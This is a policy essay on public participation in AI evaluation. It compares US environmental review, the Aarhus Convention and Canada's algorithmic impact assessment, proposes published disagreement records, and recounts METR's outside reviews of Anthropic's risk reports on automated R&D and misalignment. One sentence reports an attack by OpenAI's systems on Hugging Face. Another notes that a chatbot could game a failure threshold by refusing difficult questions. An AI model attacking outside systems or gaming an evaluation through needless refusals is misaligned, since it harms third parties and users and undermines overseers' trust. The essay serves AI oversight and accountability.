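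A similar law would have made Amsterdam publish the Participation Council's objection to the welfare model, that profiling every applicant was disproportionate, along with a reply. The Council still could not have stopped the model, but city councillors, who learned of the project only in March 2023, could have read the objection and the reply a year earlier.

The Supreme Court's rejection of worst-case analysis is also relevant to how a criterion should treat uncertainty. The Council on Environmental Quality required such an analysis until 1986. Critics pointed out that one can always imagine something worse, and the Council then told agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence instead. AI developers can be more definite by reporting the highest error rate consistent with their test results.

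### How far courts now defer to agencies

The Sandy Butte ruling still required agencies to study the damage properly, but the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) made that requirement much harder to enforce.

Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and published a statement of more than 3,600 pages. In it, the board noted that the railway could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it did not fully analyse the damage from either. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and an appeals court cancelled the board's approval.

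The Board argued that it did not have to analyse the effects of the wells and refineries because they would be separate projects that it had no power to regulate. The appeals court thought the Board should have analysed those effects because they were reasonably foreseeable.

All eight justices who took part sided with the Board, though three agreed only with the result. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even when those effects are foreseeable. It also told courts to accept an agency's choices about what to study, and in how much detail, as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A court need not cancel an approval over a flawed statement unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's mind.

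That last condition puts objectors at a disadvantage, because an agency that has already weighed the benefits and decided to go ahead can usually say that one more chapter would have made no difference. If the same standard applied to AI, a company selling face-search software could measure wrong matches but leave out what police do to the people matched, on the grounds that it does not control the police. For someone arrested by mistake, the arrest is most of the harm. An AI rule should therefore list the later decisions an assessment must cover.

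### What the repeal left in place

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order that required the Council on Environmental Quality to write binding rules. The council removed its rules that April and confirmed the decision in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures. The table compares the old rules with those in the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) and the handbook it describes.

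| Step | 1978 rules | Interior's procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a full review | Public notice and scoping | Public notice with a request for comments |
| Alternatives | A reasonable range, including no action | A reasonable range; including no action is encouraged |
| Draft statement | Required | Optional |
| Comment on the draft | At least 45 days | Optional |
| Final statement | Required | Required, normally within two years and 150 pages |

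In 2023, Congress required public comment for the first time, but only when an agency announces that it will prepare an environmental impact statement. The Interior Department argues that this is all Congress asked for, and that comments are especially useful at this stage because local people may know things about the land that officials don't.

There is a good argument for early comment, but people can't dispute findings that don't exist yet. The Department of Game could challenge the predicted effect on deer because it had a draft to respond to. AI developers should therefore ask for comments twice. Before testing, people can argue about the harm definition and the acceptance threshold without knowing which choice would favour the developer. After testing, they can argue about whether the evidence supports the verdict.

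The rule about responsible opposing views is gone, along with the rest of the council's rules, and Interior mentions no replacement in its account of its new procedures. NEPA itself still requires an agency to include with its proposal the views of federal, state and local agencies that set or enforce environmental standards, and to make those views available to the public. That requirement would probably still cover the state's estimate of the deer losses. The residents' objections would not have the same protection, although an agency that ignored a serious one might struggle to show a court that its decision was reasonable.

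Practice now differs between agencies. The Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, kept its procedures in regulations, saying that its agencies need clear standards (USDA, 2026). The Department of the Interior moved most of its procedures to a handbook, which it can change more quickly. The Department of Energy may depart from its procedures case by case, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025). Van Ness Feldman, a law firm, concludes that agencies have curtailed public involvement overall.

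Interior says its bureaus have regularly invited comments on drafts anyway, and lists projects ranging from logging to a national park road. It describes these examples as environmental assessments, the shorter kind of review, so they don't show what will happen with the most damaging projects. A voluntary comment period is also easiest to skip when an agency expects strong opposition.

### Whether comments change decisions

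The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports about 108,385 submissions on the repeal, of which some 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique comments. None changed the council's conclusion, and it adopted the repeal without amendment. This is weak evidence about how much comments achieve in general, because the council believed it no longer had the authority to keep the rules.

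Interior received about 6,600 submissions on its own rule, 458 of them unique. After many objections, it put its procedures for working with state, local and tribal governments back into regulation. When one commenter pointed out that the handbook did not say whether a full statement had to include a no-action alternative, Interior clarified that it did not have to. But Interior refused to restore compulsory comment on drafts, which was the main dispute.

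Comments on a particular project may have more influence than comments on a rule. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program says reviews have improved agency decisions in many instances, for example by bringing out better alternatives. It gives no count, and a count would be hard to interpret. An agency that expects criticism may drop its worst option before publishing a draft, and comparing the draft with the final statement would not reveal this. At Sandy Butte, the Forest Service chose the second-largest resort it had studied, but that does not show that comments persuaded it to reject the largest.

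### Delay and cost

The Supreme Court blamed lawsuits under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) for making construction slower and more expensive. The best recent figures on how long environmental reviews take come from a January 2025 report by the Council on Environmental Quality, though the Department of the Interior disputes the report.

| Period | Statements completed | Median time |
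|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 621 | 3.5 years |
| 2017–2020 | 436 | 3.1 years |
| 2021–2024 | 232 | 2.4 years |

Reviews were getting faster before the repeal. Interior replies that agencies were also finishing far fewer reviews, and that Congress had provided hundreds of millions of dollars in extra funding for them. Either could explain the improvement. Interior is also right that a median of 2.4 years still exceeded the two-year limit Congress set in 2023.

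The figures don't show that public comment caused the delay. The minimum comment period of 45 days is about 5% of 2.4 years, though agencies also need time to write replies. For the Utah railway, the final statement came ten months after the draft, and the Board approved the line four months later. The court case then took almost three and a half years. This is only one case, but it suggests that a developer could publish a draft and answer comments without adding years to a project.

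There is less evidence on cost. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most agencies did not routinely track what their reviews cost. The Department of Energy did, and it paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement from 2003 to 2012. A few extremely expensive reviews raised the average to $6.6 million. An AI assessment should usually cost much less, since it doesn't need years of fieldwork and can reuse the developer's tests. Amsterdam's entire welfare project, including the model, cost about €535,000.

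### Stronger rights under the Aarhus Convention

NEPA sets out duties for agencies. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty whose members include the EU and the UK, instead gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and have those decisions reviewed.

Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to supply it. It can refuse on certain grounds, such as commercial confidentiality. For decisions on projects such as power stations and large factories, the public must be able to take part early, "when all options are open". The authority must take due account of what people say and publish its decision with reasons. These rules don't require it to answer each objection or give the public a veto.

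Since the Utah railway ruling, the treaty's biggest difference from NEPA has been its right to review. People with a sufficient interest in a decision, or whose rights it affects, can challenge its substance and procedure before a court or another independent body. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements count as having a sufficient interest. The process must be fair and not prohibitively expensive. Members of the public can also complain to the treaty's compliance committee, though its findings don't bind national courts.

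Anyone who challenges the substance of a decision still has to show that it was unlawful. If the law sets no limit on false alerts from police cameras, a court may have nothing to compare the police's threshold with. The right to information would be useful straight away, because a residents' group with the test results for each ethnic group could reach its own verdict. To get those results from a private developer, the group would first need a law that extended the right to companies.

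### What Canada's algorithmic impact assessment keeps

In 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed that public agencies assess algorithms much as they assess building projects. The proposal included a public comment period and a way for affected people to challenge a poor assessment. Governments have since adopted the assessment more readily than the rights to comment and challenge. For example, the EU's AI Act will require some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights and notify a regulator, but not to publish a draft.

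Canada has one of the most developed schemes. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and applies to federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

| Step in the 1978 environmental rules | Canada's directive |
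|---|---|
| Scoping with the public | Dropped; a standard questionnaire sets the topics |
| Comparison with no action | Mostly dropped |
| Draft and public comment | Dropped |
| Written answers to objections | Dropped |
| Published final assessment | Kept |
| Record of decision | Partly kept; riskier systems need senior approval, but the department need not publish a comparison of its options |

The questionnaire touches on the no-action alternative by asking whether the department considered a process without automation, why it preferred automation, and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. But a department can answer that its staff have a backlog without measuring how often they make mistakes. A proper comparison would give each affected group's error rates and waiting times under both the current process and the system.

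The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four levels of impact. Up to 25% of the maximum score is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the score. For example, a system for screening benefit claims that scores 55% would drop from Level III to Level II, because the deduction lowers its score to about 47%.

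The change matters because the directive attaches duties to each level. At Level III, a human must make the final decision and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Neither rule applies at Level II. The directive is stronger here than NEPA, which lets an agency proceed as it chooses once it has described the damage. But the department does its own scoring, and it can earn some of the points for reducing risk by consulting people outside government, whether or not it acts on what they say. A consultation in which everyone objected could therefore help move a system to a lower level.

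The department must also obtain a peer review at Level II and above, and publish it or a summary. The reviewer can come from a university or a non-governmental organisation, among other places, so the department could choose an expert whom the affected community trusts, but it could also choose a contractor. The directive leaves that choice to the department under review, whereas Superfund grants let residents hire their own adviser.

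People can contest a decision made about them, and the department must explain it and tell them about any way to appeal. This could help someone whose benefit claim the system wrongly flagged, but not a group that thinks the system flags too many people, because each appeal concerns one person's case and does not change the threshold.

Canada could restore much of what it dropped without creating a new document. The government already advises departments to complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and before the system goes into use. A department could publish the first version as a draft, with the current process as the no-action alternative, and publish its answers to objections in the second. The directive also requires an update when a system's functions or scope change, which suits AI better than a statement written for a railway that is built only once. But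 a department can raise a decision threshold without changing what the system does or whom it covers, so the directive should require an update for that too.

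## Writing down a disagreement about a model's evaluation

A disagreement record is a published entry that gives both sides' criteria, the verdict under each, the developer's reply and the status of the dispute. The reply helps readers only if they can tell what the two sides disagreed about. If a company wrote only that "some groups raised concerns about accuracy, which we considered carefully", readers would not learn whether the model fails by those groups' standards.

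Nobody has tried the format proposed here as a whole. Its parts come from existing practices, mainly ANSI's rules for answering objections, the record of decision in US environmental review, and outside reviews of one AI company's risk reports.

### What each field is for

The record of a disagreement starts with the model version, because a verdict applies only to the version tested. It should also give the test date and any setting that changes the results, such as a decision threshold. Otherwise, a developer could answer a complaint about one version with results from another.

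The contested part of the criterion comes next. The field also needs an option for disputes about whether the model should exist.

Each side then writes its own definition of harm and the highest failure rate it would accept. A definition is precise enough if two strangers who use it to grade the same answers find roughly the same number of harmful ones. An objector who would not accept the model at any failure rate should be able to write that instead of 0%, which a developer could mistake for a request for a better model.

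The entry also records who is objecting, whom they speak for, and how they know those people's views. A charity that surveyed 400 claimants and a charity that asked three of its own staff may both say they represent claimants, but the first has much better evidence of what claimants want.

The verdict field lists a verdict for every combination of the two sides' definitions and thresholds, since they may disagree about both. In the reply, the developer accepts or rejects each point and gives reasons. The status is "open" until the developer replies. After that, it is "resolved" if the objector accepts the reply or withdraws the objection, and "unresolved" otherwise. As under ANSI's rules, silence does not count as withdrawal.

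The entry ends by naming the person or body that decided whether to use the model and listing the events that would reopen the matter. Naming the decision-maker shows objectors whom to approach and prevents a company from attributing the choice to "the evaluation".

### A benefits-advice chatbot

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits on a city's website. It tests the chatbot on 2,000 prompts and fails any answer that contains a false statement about who qualifies, how much they get or how to claim. A claimants' group grades the same answers and also fails those that are true but leave out something that could cost a person money, such as the deadline for an appeal.

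| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2.1, tested in March on 2,000 prompts |
| Contested parts | Harm definition and acceptance threshold |
| Developer's criterion | False statements in no more than 2% of answers |
| Community's criterion | False statements or costly omissions in no more than 0.5% of answers |
| Who objected, and for whom | A claimants' group, for people who claim benefits in the city; it held meetings with 40 of them |
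| Verdicts | Passes the developer's criterion with 24 failures (1.2%); fails the community's with 58 (2.9%) |
| Developer's reply | Omissions are not failures, because every answer links to the city's full guidance; 0.5% is too strict, because staff on the city's phone line give false answers in 3% of calls |
| Status | Unresolved |
| Who decided | The city's head of benefits, who approved the launch in May |
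| What reopens the matter | A new version, a change in benefit rules, or 12 or more failures by the developer's definition in a quarterly check of 500 real answers |

The group could check the reply by finding out how many people follow the links and whether phone staff answer questions as simple as the ones in the test.

The next table shows the verdict for all four combinations. The 95% confidence intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small percentages.

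| Harm definition | Failures | 95% confidence interval | Threshold of 2% | Threshold of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | 24 (1.2%) | 0.8% to 1.8% | Pass | Fail |
| Community's | 58 (2.9%) | 2.3% to 3.7% | Fail | Fail |

The model passes only under the developer's own definition and threshold. If the developer conceded either one, the pass would become a fail. No interval contains either threshold, so a larger test of the same kind would be unlikely to change any verdict.

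Setting the threshold halfway between the two, at 1.25%, would not help much. It would allow 25 failures, so the chatbot would pass by a single answer under the developer's definition and still fail under the community's.

If the company fixed the 34 omissions and nothing else changed, both definitions would give 24 failures. The chatbot would then pass at 2% and fail at 0.5% under either definition, so only the threshold would remain in dispute. The company would have to show the improvement on new prompts, since it could otherwise correct only the answers it knew were wrong. To pass at 0.5% with the whole interval below the threshold, the chatbot could have no more than three failures in 2,000 answers.

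The intervals account for chance in the choice of prompts but not for doubtful grading. If the group's members disagreed about whether ten of the omissions would cost anyone money, removing those ten would leave a count of 48, or 2.4%, with an interval from 1.8% to 3.2%. The chatbot would still fail the 2% threshold on the measured rate, but the evidence would no longer be clear because the interval would include 2%. The record should therefore link to the individual grades as well as the totals.

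### When to keep dissent and when to set it aside

A developer can't give every comment its own entry, so it needs a way to tell which disagreements matter. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) offer a framework for this in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They worry about what they call perspectival homogenization, which happens when developers suppress relevant disagreement without good reason. Majority voting can cause it by eliminating a minority's judgments, and weighted averaging by diluting them. It can also happen before anyone votes, if the developer never recruits people who would have disagreed.

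Suppose five people grade each of the chatbot's answers, and only one is a benefits adviser who has seen claimants miss an appeal deadline. If only the adviser notices the 34 omissions, a majority vote will record 24 failures rather than 58. The model would seem to pass at 2% because of how the developer combined the grades.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can be informative even when a question has a right answer, whereas many developers assume it is informative only in matters of taste or values. They expect disagreement to be useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on knowledge that people gain from their own circumstances. Doctors disagree about clinical data, for example, and people who probe a model for biological security risks need several kinds of expertise. In routine tasks, differences in people's backgrounds may matter little.

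Fazelpour and Fleisher also say that not every minority view deserves to be preserved. They draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that marginalised people can come to understand some things better than others do. According to the theory, they gain this advantage by examining and resisting their situation together, not just by belonging to a group. A developer that recruits five benefit claimants at random might therefore miss what a claimants' organisation has learned from hundreds of appeals. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnerships with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups.

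Fazelpour and Fleisher would weigh a dissenting judgment by the quality of the reasons behind it. A judgment counts for less if the person has no evidence or reasons badly, and for more if several people reach it independently from different evidence. Developers can apply this test only if they ask for reasons, which they seldom do in rating tasks. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of an evaluator who spots a privacy risk because she knows about other datasets that someone could combine with the model's output. If she can only tick a box, she looks like an outlier because developers can't see her reason.

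A dissenting view can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because it can be evidence about how far to trust a conclusion. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. If well-informed graders disagree about a fifth of the answers, readers should be less confident in the failure rate, whichever side is right. Readers can't take that disagreement into account if the record gives only the final count.

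The framework is based on existing research in philosophy, psychology and organisational science rather than on a trial with developers. Fazelpour and Fleisher deliberately limit it to the benefits of disagreement for knowledge, leaving aside political reasons for respecting dissent. The framework therefore works better for the chatbot's harm definition, where the adviser knows something the company doesn't about what happens when an answer omits a deadline, than for its acceptance threshold. A claimant who understands all the results and still won't accept a 2% failure rate doesn't lack evidence, and the framework gives a developer no grounds for discounting that refusal.

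Letting the developer judge whose reasoning is poor is also risky. A reasonable safeguard is to record every distinct objection, even if it doesn't affect the verdict, along with the developer's reason for giving it little weight. An objector who thinks that reason is unfair can then dispute it.

### Where outside dissent appears now

Model cards have no obvious place to record a disagreement about an evaluation. The template that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 covers the model's version, intended use, metrics and test data. It also includes a contact for questions or comments, but no section for publishing the comments.

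System cards, the long documents that accompany major new models, sometimes include text by outsiders. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, contributed a summary of its tests to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This is better than a company's paraphrase, but readers see only the agreed text and can't tell whether the draft was more critical.

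Outside reviewers have more room to disagree when their reviews are published separately. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, which they wrote for METR. Anthropic did neither, though the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments. That month, Anthropic also started giving a METR team the kind of access that employees have, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

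Since April 2026, Anthropic's own rules have also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of these rules by the research organisation GovAI, describes the risk reports as a welcome gain in transparency but finds that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

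These arrangements are for experts. For models that could automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party". Affected people have a stake in the result, so on a strict reading they would not qualify. Disinterested reviewers make sense for a technical claim, but a company that hears only from them will not find out whether the people who bear the risk accept its threshold.

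### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR's best-known disagreement with Anthropic is about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

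Anthropic's policy counts a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a "dramatic acceleration" if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms would normally multiply a company's effective resources by nine in a year, the doubled rate would multiply them by 81 (9 × 9).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. According to Brinsa, METR had also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that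 the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In METR's view, then, the public report understated the acceleration.

The two sides had similar estimates and differed mainly over how to treat uncertainty. If a company crosses the threshold only when its central estimate reaches two, 1.97 is not enough. If it crosses when a figure above two is plausible, the threshold was met, because Anthropic had already conceded in its private report that such a figure was plausible. A disagreement record would give the verdict under each rule, so readers could see that the result depended on a small difference in wording.

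The record would also have to separate claims about July from claims about October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on the same day as the review, covers the later period. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic's models were by then improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That conclusion may be right about October, but it does not show that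 the August report was wrong about July.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its October assessment, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A disagreement record should copy this practice. If the benefits chatbot's developer relied on private data about the phone line, it should disclose that in its reply and state whether its conclusion would stand without the data.

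Anthropic's response is also hard to find. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The risk report, the review and this response are on three different websites, and a single entry could bring them together.

METR had published an earlier dissent in May (METR, 2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought that the company's February report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A record of only the two verdicts would have left out this dispute, because both sides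 would have passed the model.

These examples show that a company can let a critic publish a serious disagreement about its evaluation. They are weaker evidence that an affected community could do the same. METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, and it judged the models against Anthropic's own threshold. The claimants' group has no such access and wants a different threshold.

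### How records fail

Many objections will be vague at first. "The chatbot isn't safe for vulnerable people" may be true, but a developer can't test it. Rather than reject the objection, the developer should have an independent adviser help the objector find a chatbot answer that shows the problem and identify the part of the criterion it concerns. Someone who thinks a machine should never advise people on benefits has already explained the dispute, so the adviser should not press them for a failure rate. The entry should keep the objector's own words beside the adviser's version, because summaries lose details. For example, the one-sentence summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but leaves out that METR's estimate was for well-specified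 tasks.

Developers may also reply vaguely, for example with "We take accuracy very seriously and will keep your feedback in mind." A reply that would fit any objection to any model is probably empty. Developers should have to accept or reject each point and identify the evidence or value judgment behind their answer. A developer that rejects the 0.5% threshold because a stricter chatbot would refuse too many questions should state how many it would refuse. The record also needs a deadline for replies, and if the developer misses it, the entry should show that publicly.

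An entry may also sit untouched while the model changes. A promise to "keep the matter under review" gives nobody a reason to look at it again, so the conditions for reopening should be observable events, such as the chatbot's trigger of 12 failures in 500 answers, and a named person should check for them. If the true failure rate were still 1.2%, a quarterly check would set off this trigger by chance only about 2% of the time. If the rate had risen to 2.9%, the check would do so nearly 80% of the time. A trigger of seven failures would catch more real problems, but it would reopen the dispute by chance in well over a third of checks.

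Whoever reopens an entry should add to it without overwriting what is there. If a developer could replace an old entry after fixing the model, nobody could see that the objectors had been right. In May, METR kept its original review of the February report online alongside its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR explained the differences in an appendix and recommended that readers refer to the original.

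The record can also harm the people it is meant to help. A claimant who criticises the chatbot may fear that the office running it will treat her next claim less favourably. Removing her name might not be enough, because an example that mentions a rare illness and a recent eviction could identify her to a caseworker. An organisation can instead object on behalf of its members, and the published entry can describe them in general terms and use invented prompts that reproduce the same mistake. Readers can't check whom the organisation speaks for, so an independent body, such as an ombudsman, could inspect the membership list in private and confirm the number of members given in the entry. Objectors should also be able to take their names off the record later without withdrawing the objection.

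## Settling the dispute: agreement, outside decision and appeal

A published record can leave a dispute unresolved for years, but a hospital or a city still has to decide whether to use the model. Sometimes the two sides can agree on terms that neither would have chosen alone. Otherwise an outsider has to decide, and most outsiders can answer only some of the questions in dispute.

### Adopting the stricter criterion

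The simplest settlement is for the developer to accept the community's criterion. This works if any model that meets it would also meet the developer's. In the benefits chatbot example, the claimants' group counts every failure that the developer counts and allows fewer in total, so a chatbot that passed the group's criterion would also pass the developer's.

The settlement could still backfire if the developer got failures below 0.5% by making the chatbot refuse difficult questions, which would send people with the most complicated claims to the phone line. The agreement should therefore limit refusals too. For a model that flags cases, the two sides might want to limit different errors, so that neither side's criterion is stricter overall. Patients who want fewer missed melanomas and a clinic that wants fewer needless examinations would move the decision threshold in opposite directions,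 so only a better model could satisfy both.

A stricter threshold also takes more testing, as with the limit on false alerts from police cameras. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, a test without failures needs enough independent cases, n, to bring (1 − p)^n down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table gives the results, rounded up. The last column applies them to missed melanomas in a population where one person in 500 has the disease.

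| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | People to examine to find enough melanomas, if the model misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 74,500 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |

If a community asks for a limit of 0.1% instead of 2%, the test must be 20 times as large. If an expert charges €20 to grade each chatbot answer, the cost rises from about €3,000 to €60,000. If the limit must hold separately for six ethnic groups, the test needs nearly 18,000 cases. A developer could find melanomas much faster in a specialist clinic, but those cancers may be more obvious than the ones a general practitioner sees.

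A good model can also easily fail a test of this size. A model whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of finishing without a failure, whatever the limit is. If its rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A developer that expects a few failures should plan a larger test from the start, because adding cases until the result looks good makes a pass unreliable.

### Limiting use, running a pilot or paying compensation

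The two sides can restrict a model to settings where it meets both criteria. This works when most of the failures occur in settings the deployer can recognise. Suppose 52 of the chatbot's 58 failures by the group's definition came from 600 prompts about appeals, and the other six came from the remaining 1,400 prompts. The failure rate on those 1,400 is 0.43%, so the city could let the chatbot answer everything except questions about appeals.

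But the parties would have chosen the easy questions after seeing the results, and the 95% confidence interval for six failures in 1,400 is 0.2% to 0.9%. They should confirm the result on new prompts. The chatbot must also recognise "they stopped my money" as a question about appeals, even when the person writing it doesn't know that an appeal is possible.

Some restrictions would be worse than the original problem. A police force that searched only for White suspects, because the software makes few wrong matches for them, would reduce its errors by discriminating openly. Restrictions also tend to loosen once a system is in place, so the agreement should name someone outside the deployer who must approve any wider use.

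A pilot suits a dispute about evidence, as long as any harm is reversible and someone will notice it quickly. Before it starts, the parties agree on what result will stop it and who can switch the model off. Frequent checks increase the chance of wrongly stopping a satisfactory model. If a year-long pilot has a monthly check on new cases, and each check has a 5% chance of this error, the chance of at least one error is 46%. Reducing the chance to about 0.4% per check brings the total back to 5%, but makes the pilot slower to detect a bad model.

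The rule should also cover a pilot that ends without a clear answer. If the model stays in use by default, the developer benefits from a pilot too small to show anything. Where mistakes could be serious, the deployer can first run the model without acting on its output. This measures how often the model flags the wrong people, but not how investigators would treat them.

Compensation works best when errors are discovered and money can make up for them. A city that paid €500 for each needless investigation and carried out 200 a year would pay €100,000. This would give it a reason to raise the decision threshold whenever the additional cases caught at the lower threshold were worth less than the payments. If people had to apply and only one in five did, the city would pay only €20,000 and have less reason to raise the threshold, so payment should be automatic.

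A patient may never learn that the model missed their melanoma, and money is a poor remedy for a late diagnosis. Two sides that disagree about how bad a false alarm is will also disagree about how much compensation it warrants. Someone who objects to profiling altogether isn't offering to accept it in exchange for money.

### What each outside decider can settle

The parties should choose a decider that can rule on what they disagree about. The table shows the usual position, though national laws differ.

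| Decider | Who can bring a case | What it can review | Does its decision bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Either side, if the other agrees to take part | Anything both sides will discuss | Only if they sign an agreement |
| Expert panel | Usually the developer or regulator that set it up | Test methods and evidence; the threshold if someone asks it to | Usually not, unless the parties agree beforehand |
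| Regulator | Anyone can often complain, but the regulator chooses which cases to pursue | Compliance with the law; it can set a threshold if the law lets it | Yes, subject to appeal |
| Elected body | Its own members, sometimes after a petition | Tolerance, and whether a public body should use the model at all | Yes for its own administration; for companies, only through legislation |
| Court | People whose rights or interests are at stake, and in some countries organisations acting for them | Whether the decision was lawful | Yes, subject to appeal |

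An elected body is the only one on the list that can normally reject a model simply because people don't want it. But it may hear about the model too late to affect the outcome, as in Amsterdam, where the council voted after the alderman had ended the pilot.

### Mediation over kidney disease in Nicaragua

The World Bank Group has long mediated between companies and the people their projects affect. Its private lending arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), finances companies in developing countries, and anyone affected by a project it finances can complain to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). If the complainants and the company both agree, CAO mediates. If not, it can investigate whether IFC followed its own environmental and social policies, but it can't order the company to do anything.

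In 2008, former sugar workers and their neighbours in western Nicaragua complained about Nicaragua Sugar Estates, which had a $55 million IFC loan. Many of them had chronic kidney disease and blamed the company's practices. An association of people with the disease entered mediation with the company, and the two sides jointly chose researchers from Boston University. They asked the researchers what was causing the disease and whether the company's practices had anything to do with it.

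The researchers found signs of declining kidney function in field workers over a harvest season. They thought heat and dehydration could plausibly have contributed but could not establish the cause. In the meantime, the company agreed to provide members of the association with support, including food and medical care.

Choosing the researchers together made it harder for either side to dismiss the findings, and an AI developer and its critics could choose a testing laboratory in the same way. Mediation also got help to sick people before anyone knew why they were sick. But it left the company's responsibility undecided and did not bind any other plantation.

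The company also had an international lender that cared about the complaint. A developer with no such lender can decline to take part. A city that buys a model could apply some of the same pressure by making mediation a condition of the contract.

### Expert panels and the independence of evaluators

An expert panel is best suited to questions of evidence, such as whether a test was large enough. Its advice may be non-binding, as with the FDA's advisory panels. For the most advanced AI models, third-party evaluators do most of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

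Evaluators usually need a company's permission to see an unreleased model, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. She did not identify any suppressed finding, so her remark is better evidence that the incentive exists than that it changes what evaluators report.

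Personal ties have caused suspicion too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR, which took part in the investigation. METR says it takes no money from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People in the field reply that the field is small and that former employees of these companies understand the models best. Both points are fair, but neither would reassure someone who already distrusts the company.

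Restricted access can distort an evaluation even if the evaluator is impartial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, the company announced that staff from four organisations would become embedded assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

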